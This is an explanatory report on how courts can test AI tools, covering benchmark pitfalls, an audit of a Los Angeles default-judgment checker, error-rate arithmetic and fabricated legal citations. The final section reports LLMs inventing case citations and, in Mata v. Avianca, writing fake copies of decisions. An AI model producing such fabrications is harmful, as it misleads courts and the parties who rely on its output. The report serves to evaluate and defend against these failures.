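If a model's training data contained the questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory, and even a perfect grader wouldn't solve that problem. Pires and colleagues say that several of their examinations took place after most of the models finished training, but they can't check what the companies trained on. One Polish examination was new when the models answered it. Without retrieval, GPT-4.1 scored 72% on it and 77.9% on past Polish examinations. Training on the past answers could explain the gap, but so could harder questions or chance, since the new examination had only 50 questions.

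Even if old questions haven't leaked into a model's training data, they can inflate its score when developers use them to choose a method. Karp and colleagues tested several retrieval methods on past examinations and chose the one that worked best. GPT-4.1 scored 88.4% with that method on the past examinations but 74% on the new one, where a simpler method tried afterwards scored 84%. A vendor who adjusts a product until it does well on a public benchmark will probably see a similar drop in court.

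Many legal questions also have no agreed answer. Guha and colleagues restricted LegalBench to questions with objectively correct answers, so a good score is little evidence of how a model handles questions on which "reasonable minds may differ". Suppose a lease requires written notice, the landlord sends a text message, and two appeal courts disagree about whether that is enough. If the answer key accepts only one view, a careful draft that takes the other will be marked wrong. The risk is greatest when courts ask a model what a contract or statute means. Some scholars and judges support this practice, but *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that LLMs are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. A benchmark with a fixed answer key can't settle that dispute.

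A draft ruling can reach the correct outcome for bad reasons. If the Polish examiners had graded only which party won, Claude's draft could have received full marks instead of 30 points. The reasons matter to the losing party, who has to decide whether to appeal, and to later courts that look to the ruling for guidance.

Vendors may also present outcome prediction as legal reasoning. One LegalBench task has the model read a Canadian tax court's decision and identify the outcome, which tests reading comprehension because the court has already decided. Predicting a result before the decision is harder, but it still doesn't require legal reasoning. If a court rejects 85% of late appeals, a program that always predicts rejection for them will be right 85% of the time.

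Examinations usually supply the facts. One Magis-Bench question describes a company that owes 200,000 reais in contributions, sets out the government's arguments, and tells candidates not to add any facts. In a real case, the parties may disagree about what happened, and the evidence may be incomplete. Paar (2026) argues that AI can't take over the role of a judge, and lists the social skills needed for fact-finding among the abilities it lacks. No examination result could prove Paar's broad claim about judging, but an examination that supplies the facts can't test whether a model can find them.

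The Polish team's software assumed that a party had met any formal requirement the exam case didn't mention, such as attaching the power of attorney. That was reasonable in an examination, where the description gives the relevant details. In a real file, a missing power of attorney may be the defect that the registry needs to find.

Local law is another gap. LegalBench is weighted towards American law and contracts, so it offers little help to a family court in Portugal. Even within one country, as Williams points out, a tool tuned to one state's law may fail in another. Training on local text doesn't guarantee good judgments either. Bielik, trained mainly on Polish text, scored close to GPT-4.1 on the knowledge test but wrote by far the worst judgment. According to the limitations section of the Polish study, all three drafts named a panel of three members when the case called for one. A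 passage on Claude's draft reports the opposite error, but either way the model got a basic rule of local procedure wrong.

Benchmarks often state the issue that a model ought to notice by itself. In the LegalBench forum task, the question mentions public benefits, so the model only has to confirm or deny that they are relevant. A clerk reading a tenant's letter gets no such hint. The Magis-Bench question about the company similarly lists the arguments that the judgment must address. A rubric can penalise a model for omitting a point only if the examiners thought to include that point.

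An average can also hide rare but grave errors. If a model scored 7 on all but one of the 74 Magis-Bench questions, and got zero on that one for convicting the wrong defendant, its average would fall by less than 0.1. Accuracy can hide errors too when the cases that matter are rare. Only 4% of the appeals in the Polish data on formal requirements were late, so a program could miss every late appeal and still be 96% accurate on that point. Williams adds that a failure rate isn't always the right standard, because a single fabricated citation in a filed brief is a different kind of failure from a 5% miss rate in document review. The Polish examiners dealt with this problem by disqualifying a candidate for one fundamental error, whatever the total score.

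### Comparing models with human judges

Some researchers compare models with judges instead of using an answer key. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

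Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. Law students in the same experiment behaved similarly, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like the judges by changing its instructions, but failed. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones* describes the influence of the defendant's attributes on the judges as marginal. The human results are also fairly uncertain because the 31 judges were split among four versions.

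The experiment doesn't establish whether the model or the judges decided better. That depends on whether one thinks judges should follow precedent whoever the defendant is, or that experienced judges see something the rule misses. For an evaluator, the experiment's method is more useful than its result. A court can change one fact in a test file and check whether the output changes as it should. For example, a tenant's stay in hospital may affect an application to extend a deadline, but the tenant's surname should not.

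*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal Ayal, Elyoseph and Solomon, 2026) compares sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did. Sentences from all three models were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the researchers take as a sign that well-prompted models can sentence more accurately.

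That conclusion depends on treating the average as the right answer. This benchmark, which Gazal Ayal and colleagues call conservative, favours any method that avoids extremes. Suppose five judges impose 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years. Their average is 6, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A program that answers "7 years" to every case without reading it differs by only one year. If the judges as a group were too harsh, the program would reproduce their mistake and still count as accurate.

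A consistent tool might help a court notice when people who did the same thing unfairly receive very different sentences because they came before different judges. But consistent decisions can also be consistently biased. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes an experiment in which models acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They varied less than human jurors and were less inclined to find a defendant guilty, but showed the same psychological biases.

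*LLMs on Trial* (2025) reports that neither a model's size nor its release date had a significant effect on its fairness in judicial decisions. A court that wants to test for bias should vary the facts that ought not to affect the outcome, and repeat the test after an update, because the newer model may be no fairer.

### Why benchmarks are still worth using

Despite these limits, benchmarks are a useful and cheap way to make a first selection. Marking one model's answers on Magis-Bench cost between $4.43 and $5.91 per grader, or roughly $20 for all four graders. A panel of lawyers would need many hours to mark the 74 essays and judgments. At that price, a court or vendor can repeat the benchmark after every update and investigate any sudden drop in the score.

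Benchmarks also allow a fair comparison between models. If two vendors test their products on different files, the court can't tell whether the better score reflects the better product or the easier files. A shared benchmark removes that problem, provided both vendors use the same questions, instructions and graders. Pires and colleagues released their questions, the models' answers and their code, so others can check the scores.

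A low benchmark score is stronger evidence about a tool than a high one. Examination questions are usually tidier than real files, so a tool that fails when it is given the facts is unlikely to write reliable judgments from a scanned record. A court could reasonably drop a drafting tool that scores 2 out of 10 on Magis-Bench without spending staff time on further tests. A score of 7 would justify testing the tool on the court's own files, but not adopting it.

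Even a bad score applies only to the setup that produced it. On the new Polish knowledge test, Bielik's score rose from 64% without retrieval to 78% with the simpler retrieval method, while Claude's fell from 64% to 54% with the same method. A court should therefore test the product it would buy, including its search system and instructions, before rejecting or trusting it because of the model it uses.

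### Questions to put to a vendor

A vendor who quotes a score should be able to answer these questions in writing:

- **What did you test?** The answer should give the product version, the underlying model, the retrieval settings and the date. A score for the model alone doesn't cover the product.
- **Which tasks produced the score?** Ask for separate results on the tasks closest to the court's intended use. For a drafting tool, essay questions and yes/no answers are weak evidence.
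- **What would a trivial method score?** A program that always gives the most common answer provides a useful minimum.
- **Who wrote the reference answers, and under which law?** The vendor should say how it handled questions on which lawyers disagreed, and when it last updated the answers.
- **Who marked the output?** If an LLM did, ask how its marks compared with those of lawyers who didn't know who had written each answer. Agreement with other LLMs is not a substitute.
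- **Did you score the reasons or only the result?** Ask for several answers with the right outcome and low marks for reasoning. If the vendor can't find any, it may not have scored the reasoning.
- **Could the model or your engineers have seen the questions?** A later test on unpublished questions, with no adjustments in between, is the most convincing reply.
- **What were the worst failures?** The court needs the number of grave errors and the number of opportunities to make them, as well as the answers themselves. An average isn't enough.
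- **How long did it take, and did it finish?** The vendor should report unanswered questions and timeouts, and say whether it counted them as errors.
- **May we repeat the test on our own files?** If the contract or the vendor prevents this, the court has no way to find out whether the score applies to its work.

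## Testing a tool that sorts or checks cases

A court that wants to know how often a triage tool fails on the court's own files needs a sample of real cases, a correct answer for each, and a count of the tool's mistakes. A Stanford team worked with the Los Angeles Superior Court to test a tool that checks debt cases this way. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test in enough detail for another court to copy and improve on it.

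A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant hasn't responded to the lawsuit. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases. In the rest, nobody tells the court that a debt is too old or that papers are missing. Each year the court's staff check as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases. They spend about four minutes on each and have more than a dozen legal requirements to check. According to Stanford Law School, having staff check these requests already makes the court a national leader, so other courts may well let more defects through.

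The team's tool, the Default Assistant, checks whether a case file of about 55 pages satisfies each requirement. It first turns scanned pages into text and retrieves four or ten pages for each question. GPT-4.1, one of the models that failed the written Polish examination, then copies out the relevant passages. A program searches the file for these passages and discards any it can't find. The model then assesses the requirement and cites the remaining passages. If the search misses the page that proves a debt, the tool will probably report that the proof is missing and flag a sound case.

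### Written criteria and a random sample

The study covers lawsuits by debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. California law sets special requirements for these cases. A practising lawyer on the team worked with the court's judges and research attorneys to turn the requirements into written instructions, which they revised several times.

| Requirement | What the file must show |
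|---|---|
| Consistent request | The plaintiff asks for no more than it did in the complaint |
| Agreement to the debt | A contract, or a monthly statement recording a purchase, payment or balance transfer |
| Sworn declaration | A statement under penalty of perjury by someone who knows the business records |
| Charge-off balance | The amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt, with evidence |
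| Last payment date | The date, with evidence, and a lawsuit filed within four years of it |
| Debtor's address | The debtor's name and last known address, with evidence |
| Chain of title | Every company that bought the debt after the write-off, with evidence |

The team split each requirement into narrower questions, such as whether the complaint gives the date of the last payment. A case that fails any of these questions fails the requirement. Two people are more likely to agree on such a question than on whether a request is "sound", and developers can see from a wrong answer where the tool made its mistake.

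Worledge and colleagues drew a sample of 200 cases filed in 2023 and 2024, half from requests for default judgment and half from judgments the court had granted. They removed a few that didn't belong or lacked enough annotations, which left 188. The court had granted default judgment in all 188. They report the number of cases left in the requests group as 96 in one place and 92 in two others, so any rate for that group is approximate.

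The team used 20 randomly chosen cases to develop the tool and held out the other 168 for the test. They revised their instructions when the tool made mistakes on the 20 cases, so a score on those cases would make the tool look better than it is. But 20 cases are too few to reliably include rare defects. If 4% of cases have a defect that should bar judgment, there is a 44% chance that a random set of 20 contains none. A court could add some files with known defects to the development set, as long as it keeps the test set random.

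### Why past rulings make poor reference labels

The easiest reference labels to get would be the court's own rulings. Using them for this sample would have made the test useless, because all 188 cases would count as sound. Every correct warning would count as a false alarm, and a program that approved everything would score 100%. Nobody could calculate recall, because there would be no defective cases to find.

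The team therefore asked law students working as research assistants to relabel every case. The students spent an average of 14.1 minutes on each case, more than three times as long as court staff. Three of them labelled each case independently, and the majority answer became the reference label.

The new labels also give a rough idea of how well the court itself finds defects. Only the cases drawn from requests are useful for this, because the team chose the others from judgments the court had already granted. Among the requests, the annotators found six cases with defects that should have barred judgment, and the court hadn't rejected any of them. Six cases are too few for a reliable rate, because a reviewer who normally catches a third of such defects would miss all six about 9% of the time.

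The annotators may have been stricter than the law requires. A change in the study's wording gives this concern some support. The May version of *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) said that failing any requirement "prohibits" a default judgment, while the later version says only that a failure "influences the judge's decision". If judges have some discretion, granting a request with a minor defect isn't always a mistake. The concern is much weaker for a lawsuit filed after the legal deadline. A court can avoid most of this dispute by having its judges approve the criteria before anyone labels a case.

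The labels can also become outdated. The criteria reflect what the court checked in September 2025, and several judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay. If they adopt it, some files labelled as sound will become defective, and the court will have to relabel them before reusing them.

### What the audit found

Of the 188 judgments, 4% had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a missed filing deadline or missing evidence of who owned the debt. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount. In 32%, the plaintiff should have had to correct its papers first. One case can have several kinds of defect, so adding these percentages would overcount the defective cases.

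The most serious finding rests on seven or eight cases, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. If other debt plaintiffs make mistakes as often as debt buyers, that range amounts to between 600 and 2,400 judgments that the court should have refused out of 30,000 requests a year. Worledge and colleagues' estimate of more than a thousand wrong judgments a year is plausible but very uncertain.

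The audit in the May version covered only the 100 cases drawn from granted judgments. It found major defects in 4%, excessive amounts in 4% and papers that needed correcting in 37%. With the larger sample, the share of cases with excessive amounts rose to 10%. A court that budgets staff time from a single audit of 100 files could badly misjudge how much it needs.

### How closely the annotators agreed

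If two careful people often disagree about whether a file has a defect, a tool's score against their labels means little. The simplest way to check is to calculate the share of cases in which they gave the same answer, which was 92% for the charge-off balance. When defects are rare, this share can be high by chance, because two people who mostly answer "satisfied" will agree most of the time even if they choose the defective files at random.

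Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. For the charge-off balance, it was 0.50, which means that chance agreement was about 84%. Chance agreement would be that high if each annotator marked about 9% of the files as defective, because both would then say "satisfied" by chance in about 83% of cases and "not satisfied" in about 1%. The annotators' actual agreement was about eight percentage points above chance, half of the possible 16.

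If both annotators marked the same number of files as defective, these figures imply that they agreed on a defect in about nine of the 188 cases, while only one of them saw a defect in another 15. They therefore disagreed on most of the files that either of them marked as defective.

| Requirement | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Debtor's address | 95% | 0.77 |
| Chain of title | 97% | 0.65 |
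| Consistent request | 90% | 0.61 |
| Last payment date | 88% | 0.60 |
| Charge-off balance | 92% | 0.50 |
| Agreement to the debt | 100% | None |
| Sworn declaration | 100% | None |

Agreement on the last payment date was lower than on the charge-off balance, but kappa was higher because defects were more common. The last two requirements have no kappa because the annotators found no defects. Chance agreement is then 100%, and the formula divides by zero. In the May version, the requirement on agreement to the debt still had a kappa of 0.66. That value depended on very few defective files, and it could no longer be calculated after the team removed 12 cases from the sample.

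A kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 usually counts as moderate agreement, and one from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that agreement could be better and say they added the third annotation for this reason. But if each annotator independently misses 30% of defects, a majority vote of the three will still miss about 22%. The vote also can't correct an error that all three make, such as overlooking the same badly scanned page.

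A court can improve on this by having a senior research attorney decide the cases the annotators disagree on. It should also score the tool separately on the cases where all three agree. If the tool does well on those cases and badly on the others, the criteria may be the problem.

### What the tool's accuracy leaves out

Worledge and colleagues report the tool's accuracy for each requirement. The figures come from 204 reviews of the 168 held-out cases, because some cases appear more than once in the accompanying trial. In that trial, 66 law students did the checks with or without the tool. The last column below shows how accurate a program would be if it always answered "satisfied".

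| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Tool's accuracy | Always "satisfied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 87% | 84% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 89% | 91% |
| Consistent request | 18 | 93% | 91% |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 94% | 93% |
| Chain of title | 6 | 92% | 97% |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 96% | 100% |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 98% | 100% |

The imaginary program is more accurate on four of the seven requirements, even though it would never find a defect. Recall and precision would show whether the tool is useful, but Worledge and colleagues report them only for the law students, not for the tool alone.

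For the chain of title, the published accuracy of 92% means about 16 mistakes in 204 reviews. Only six of the reviews involved a defect, so at least ten of the mistakes were false alarms. Even if the tool found all six defects, only six of its roughly 22 flags would be correct, a precision of about 27%. If it missed some, its precision would be lower.

The test provides no evidence about recall for missing sworn declarations, because every file had one. The tool might approve every file that lacks one, and the test wouldn't show it. To check, a court could remove the declaration from 50 sound files and run the tool on them. Artificial defects like these are easier to find than some real ones, such as a declaration by someone who never saw the business records. But if the tool misses the easy ones, the court doesn't need to test it further.

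If the tool's mistakes on the seven requirements were independent, it would get all seven right in only about 59% of files. The true share is likely higher, because mistakes probably cluster in badly scanned files, but the court should ask for the actual figure too. The court should also repeat the test itself, since the team that tested the Default Assistant also built it.

### Published figures for other sorting tools

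Brazil's Supreme Court has a better documented example. It receives about 42,000 cases every six months, and sorting them takes staff some 22,000 hours, or about half an hour per case. The University of Brasília developed a system called VICTOR to help staff with this work. Coelho explains in a dissertation that VICTOR identifies whether an appeal raises a constitutional question that the court has already selected for a general ruling. It doesn't decide the appeal.

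For one task in *VICTOR*, Luz de Araujo, de Campos and colleagues (2020) trained models to sort pages into six categories, such as appeals, judgments and court orders. Court staff had labelled the documents. The team used 70% of the cases for training, 15% to adjust the models and the rest for testing. About 91% of the test pages belonged to the category "other", so this test has the same problem as the debt cases.

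The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. When there are several categories, a weighted average of their scores gives common categories more influence, while a simple average treats all categories equally.

| | Weighted average F1 | Simple average F1 |
|---|---|---|
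| Always "other" | 87.1 | 15.9 |
| Best model | 95.4 | 75.1 |

The best model put about 45% of the first pages of appeals in the "other" category, an error that the weighted average of 95.4 obscures. Staff who used its labels to find where an appeal starts would often fail to find it. These are the developers' own figures for a test set, and the models are much older than today's LLMs, so the figures don't establish how often the system fails in daily use.

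In the study, the court's experts expected VICTOR to identify the constitutional question more reliably if it ignored the less informative pages, but it worked better when it used every page. A court that plans to give a tool only part of each file should test it on both partial and complete files.

American courts tend to publish less detail. The National Center for State Courts' *Improving document processing with automation* describes software that checks electronic filings in Texas. At first the software got about 60% right. After the court gave it local data and staff corrected its decisions, its accuracy rose to almost 95%, which the NCSC calls better than human performance. The improvement is a good reason to test on local files, but the NCSC doesn't explain how the staff's accuracy was measured or break down the errors by type.

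That separation matters because the software can act on a filing. In a presentation to the Texas Judicial Council, eFileTexas (2024) described five software robots that work in sequence. They pick up a new filing, identify the type of document, compare it with the data the filer entered, accept, return or reject the filing, and update the clerk's records. A clerk can often correct a filing that the software wrongly accepted. If the software wrongly rejects a filing on the last day before a deadline, the party may lose the claim. An accuracy figure of 95% doesn't show how many of the errors are wrongful rejections.

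The Palm Beach County clerk's office in Florida reportedly did better. Brunette reports in *Humanizing Justice*, an article on the Thomson Reuters website, that its software files and indexes documents with 98% to 99% accuracy. Staff checked everything the software processed in a 2018 pilot, but the pilot covered only a few types of document. The Palm Beach County Clerk's *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025) says that the office now also uses AI to review applications for indigency, the status that can spare poor people court fees. The 2018 result doesn't show how accurately AI does that task, where a mistake could keep someone out of court.

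### What the error rates mean for a full caseload

A court can use recall and the share of sound cases wrongly flagged to estimate a tool's results over a year. The example below uses the number of requests and the 4% defect rate from Los Angeles, but the tool's error rates are invented. Suppose the tool catches 80% of the defective cases and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
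|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 960 | 2,880 | 3,840 |
| Not flagged | 240 | 25,920 | 26,160 |
| Total | 1,200 | 28,800 | 30,000 |

Only 960 of the 3,840 flags are correct. Precision is just 25% because there are 24 sound cases for every defective one.

A tool with a precision of 25% can still be very useful. Staff find a serious defect in one in four flagged files, compared with one in 25 files opened at random. Spending 14 minutes on each flagged file, as the annotators did, would take about 900 hours a year, while spending four minutes on each of the 30,000 files takes 2,000 hours.

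The court gets the saving only if it stops checking the other 26,160 files, 240 of which are defective. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many defects staff find today. If they would catch most of the 240, dropping the check makes those defendants worse off. If they rarely catch any, as the six cases in the Los Angeles sample suggest, the tool would help many people and leave few worse off. A court can't know which is true until it tests its own staff on the same files.

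### Moving the threshold

Many triage tools give each case a score, and the court sets the score at which the tool flags a case. The Default Assistant answers only "satisfied" or "not satisfied", but its users face a similar choice between flagging a file for any failed requirement and flagging it only for those that bar judgment. The table continues the illustrative example with three settings.

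| Setting | Defects caught | Defects missed | Sound cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few flags | 720 | 480 | 864 | 45% |
| Medium | 960 | 240 | 2,880 | 25% |
| Many flags | 1,140 | 60 | 8,640 | 12% |

If the tool flags few cases, more defendants face a judgment that the court should have refused, and a creditor may take part of their wages. If it flags many, more creditors with sound claims have to wait, and some will pay a lawyer to answer needless questions. Staff who trust the flags too much will also reject some valid requests. The software can't determine how these harms should be divided. In *Man and Machine*, a review of tools that predict reoffending, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) similarly call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical.

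Test results can at least show how much work each setting adds for each extra defect it catches. Moving from few flags to the medium setting catches 240 more defects and adds 2,016 false alarms, or about eight per extra defect. At 14 minutes per false alarm, that is about two hours of work for each unlawful judgment prevented. Moving from medium to many flags adds 32 false alarms per extra defect, or more than seven hours of work. A court might well accept two hours but not seven. Its judges should make that decision and record their reasons, because otherwise the vendor makes it by setting the default threshold.

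Vendors may avoid reporting error rates by quoting the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a tool ranks cases across all thresholds. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen defective case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six tools for pretrial release decisions, whose AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC helps a court compare two tools, but staff will use one threshold, so the court needs the error rates at that threshold.

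Scores can also mislead staff who read them as probabilities. A tool can rank cases perfectly and still give every sound file a 60% risk of being defective. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the cases it gives a 10% risk are defective. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that very few studies of criminal risk tools report calibration.

### How many files the test needs

The number of defective files affects the precision of a recall estimate much more than the total number of files does. At a 4% defect rate, a court has to label about 1,250 random files to get 50 defective ones. If the tool catches 40 of those 50, its measured recall is 80%, and the true figure probably lies between 67% and 89%. If it catches eight out of only ten, the range widens to between 49% and 94%. The Los Angeles test is closer to the ten-file case, with 11 serious defects in its 204 reviews.

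Showing that a tool almost never misses a defect takes far more files. As with the housing court's urgent evictions, a tool that gets through 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of nearly 1%, and here every trial requires a defective file. If 4% of files are defective, the court would need about 7,500 random files to find 300 defective ones.

Labelling 1,250 files would take about 880 hours if three annotators each spent 14.1 minutes on every file. The court could save time by having one annotator label everything and two more check only the files that the first annotator or the tool flagged. But this would miss any defect that both the first annotator and the tool overlooked, so the other two annotators should also check a random sample of the remaining files.

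Flagged files contain many more defects than the rest, and labelling only those files gives a good estimate of precision with little work. It can't give an estimate of recall, which also depends on the defects in files that the tool passed. Courts with central records can collect enough cases more easily. Brazil's national repository, Codex, holds more than 337 million proceedings, according to Ferrari and colleagues. A single county court may have to combine several years of files or share a test with neighbouring courts.

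### Whether the tool treats people equally

Good overall results can hide worse results for some groups. Worledge and colleagues tested for this by replacing the defendant's name throughout 155 case files with names that people commonly associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white women or men. They ran each case eight times and compared the tool's accuracy across the groups.

The largest difference, between women's and men's names, was 0.76 percentage points. The team also tested whether the differences were small enough to ignore, which is a stricter standard than failing to find a difference. It chose a margin of two percentage points and found good statistical evidence that every difference was within it. This is reassuring but not very surprising for a tool that looks up dates and amounts.

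The test can only detect bias that a name triggers. Worledge and colleagues note that addresses and spending patterns could also affect the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a similar point about criminal risk tools. These tools don't use race, but they do use age, which correlates with race in American criminal data. In debt cases, a tool might do worse on the statement layout of a small lender whose customers live mostly in poorer areas. Changing the names on those statements wouldn't reveal the problem, because the layout would stay the same.

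The swap may even remove a source of error. In real files, a person's name sometimes appears in different forms, for instance when one document leaves out the second of two surnames. A tool could mistake these for two people and report that the evidence doesn't match. If the test uses one version of the name on every page, the tool won't make that mistake during the test.

The study also compares overall accuracy, which could be equal across groups even if the kinds of error differ. Suppose the tool makes ten mistakes in 100 cases for each of two groups, and all ten are false alarms in the first group but missed defects in the second. Accuracy is 90% for both, but the mistakes delay creditors in the first group and harm defendants in the second. Detecting this difference requires separate figures for recall and false alarms, and 155 cases contain too few serious defects to provide them reliably.

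A court should therefore also compare real cases, grouped for example by postcode, language or lender. This comparison needs a large sample. If a group accounts for a tenth of the cases, a random sample of 1,250 files will contain only about five defective ones from that group. The court could label extra files from the groups it is most worried about, and report their results separately so that they don't distort the overall rate.

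### Cases at the bottom of the list

A tool that ranks cases can do harm without rejecting anyone. Suppose the housing court has 200 applications waiting, ten of them from tenants who face eviction within two working days. Clerks can open 50 files a day. The tool puts nine of the urgent cases at the top but the tenth at number 140, because it can't read the eviction date. Clerks will open that file on the third day, after the eviction.

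The AUC in this example is 0.93, which a vendor could present as excellent. The court would learn more from the share of urgent cases that the tool ranks high enough for clerks to open in time, which here is nine out of ten. That share depends on staffing. If two clerks are ill and the others open only 30 files a day, a case at number 90 will also wait until the third day, although the tool hasn't changed.

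Delays get worse if more files arrive than staff can open. If 100 new files arrive each day and staff have time for only 90, a court that always takes the highest-ranked files will have 300 waiting after 30 working days. These will mostly be the kinds of case the tool scores low, and some may never reach the top. The average wait can still look fine because most people are served quickly. The court should therefore measure the longest waits as well, and set a maximum age after which a clerk opens a file whatever its rank. The tool should also put files it can't read in a separate pile for staff, not at the bottom of the list.

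Faster sorting can also shift the backlog to staff. When the Texas software ran around the clock, staff arrived on Monday to find two and a half days' worth of approved filings. They told the court that they always felt behind, and the court now runs the software only during working hours. Timing only the software would have made the weekend work look like a benefit.

### When nobody checks the unflagged cases

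Once a tool is in use, its flags can distort the evidence used to evaluate it. In the illustrative example, staff who open only flagged files find 960 defects a year and miss the other 240. The recorded defect rate is then 3.2% instead of 4%. The tool also appears to have caught every defect, because every known defect was in a flagged file.

If the vendor trains the tool on those records, the 240 missed cases will count as examples of sound files. The next version may then become more confident that files with the same kinds of defects are sound. Even without such training, developers who adjust the tool's instructions after staff complaints will hear about false alarms much more often than missed defects, so they will probably make it flag fewer files.

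Plaintiffs may change their behaviour too. A debt buyer that files thousands of requests can notice that those without proof of the debtor's address are accepted, and stop looking for that proof. The defect then becomes more common, but the court's records show no change.

The remedy is to keep checking a random sample of unflagged files. Staff may read a file less carefully if they know the tool didn't flag it, so the court can mix these files with flagged ones and hide the tool's result until the reviewer has decided. In the example, 1,200 such checks a year would take about 280 hours and find around 11 serious defects. The court could then estimate that the tool misses roughly 240 a year. Because that estimate is based on so few defects, the true number might be anywhere from 120 to 430, but a court that checked only flagged files would not find any of them.

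## Fabricated citations in filings and how courts respond

Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have repeatedly cited nonexistent cases in court filings, usually because an AI tool made them up. A drafting tool that works from such a filing may repeat the invented precedent in a draft order. Tests that use only clean files can't detect this problem, so a court should include some filings with false citations. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes fabrications in judges' own orders as well.

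### Why a model invents a case

An American citation such as "Cinel v. Connick, 15 F.3d 1338" gives the parties' names, the volume number, the series of law reports and the first page. An LLM writes these parts one after another, each time choosing something likely to come next. The training text repeats a famous case's citation so often that the model will usually get it right. For an obscure case, the model has learned the format of a citation much better than the particular numbers. It can then combine a believable name with a believable volume and page, and it doesn't look the case up unless the product adds retrieval.

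Fabricated citations also appear in science. *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (Spider's Web, 2026) describes chatbot bibliographies that credit real researchers with papers nobody published. The wording of a request can make fabrication more likely. If a lawyer asks for a case holding that a text message counts as written notice, the request already describes the expected answer, and the model may produce such a case even if no court has ever held that.

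Asking the model whether a case it cited is real is a poor check, because the model produces its answer the same way it produced the citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, the lawyers gave the court purported copies of the decisions they had cited, but ChatGPT had written the copies as well as the citations.

### Five kinds of citation error

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton University study, sorts citation errors into five kinds and illustrates them with examples from American court records.

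| Error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | It matches no real case | A plaintiff without a lawyer in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which doesn't exist |
| Mismatched name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
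| Wrong page | The case is right, but the cited page doesn't support the point | A lawyer in Ohio gave no page at all, and the court warned that it would disregard such citations |
| Misquotation | The quoted words aren't in the case | A plaintiff in Colorado quoted a sentence about courts' power "to police themselves" that the cited Supreme Court decision doesn't contain |
| Misstated holding | The case is real but doesn't support the claim | A defence lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule on proving defamation that the decision never discusses |

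The first two are fabricated citations and the other three are distorted ones. The Ohio example fits its category loosely, since the page number was missing rather than wrong. Liu and colleagues created a clearer case for their test material by changing page 514 to page 511.

The errors also differ in how much harm they do, from a wrong page number that wastes a few minutes to a misstated holding that can change who wins. The Colorado quotation is easy to miss because the cited decision does concern courts' power to punish bad faith, so a judge who knows the decision might not check the wording.

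Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* gives a rough breakdown from LawDistrict, a company that sells legal forms online. Of 3,609 documented errors, 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations. These figures include only errors that somebody noticed, and an invented case is easier to expose than a subtle misreading, so distorted citations probably make up a larger share of all errors than the breakdown suggests.

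### How often models fabricate citations

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each prompt asked for a legal document similar to one that had got someone into trouble in court. The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, all of which the researchers checked in CourtListener, a free collection of American court decisions, and Westlaw, a subscription database. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or the case name didn't match the reference.

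About 25% of the early models' citations were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The study did not count misquotations or misstated holdings, so the share of citations with some error is at least this high and probably higher.

Even a low fabrication rate per citation can affect many briefs. If a model fabricates a share *p* of its citations and the errors are independent, the chance that a brief with 15 citations contains at least one fabrication is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵.

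| Model | Fabricated citations | Briefs with at least one, at 15 citations each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 64% |

Fabrications probably cluster in briefs on obscure questions, which would make the share of affected briefs smaller than if fabrications were spread evenly. The results also cover only one company's models, on prompts that resemble known failures. They don't show how often a legal research product with its own database would fail.

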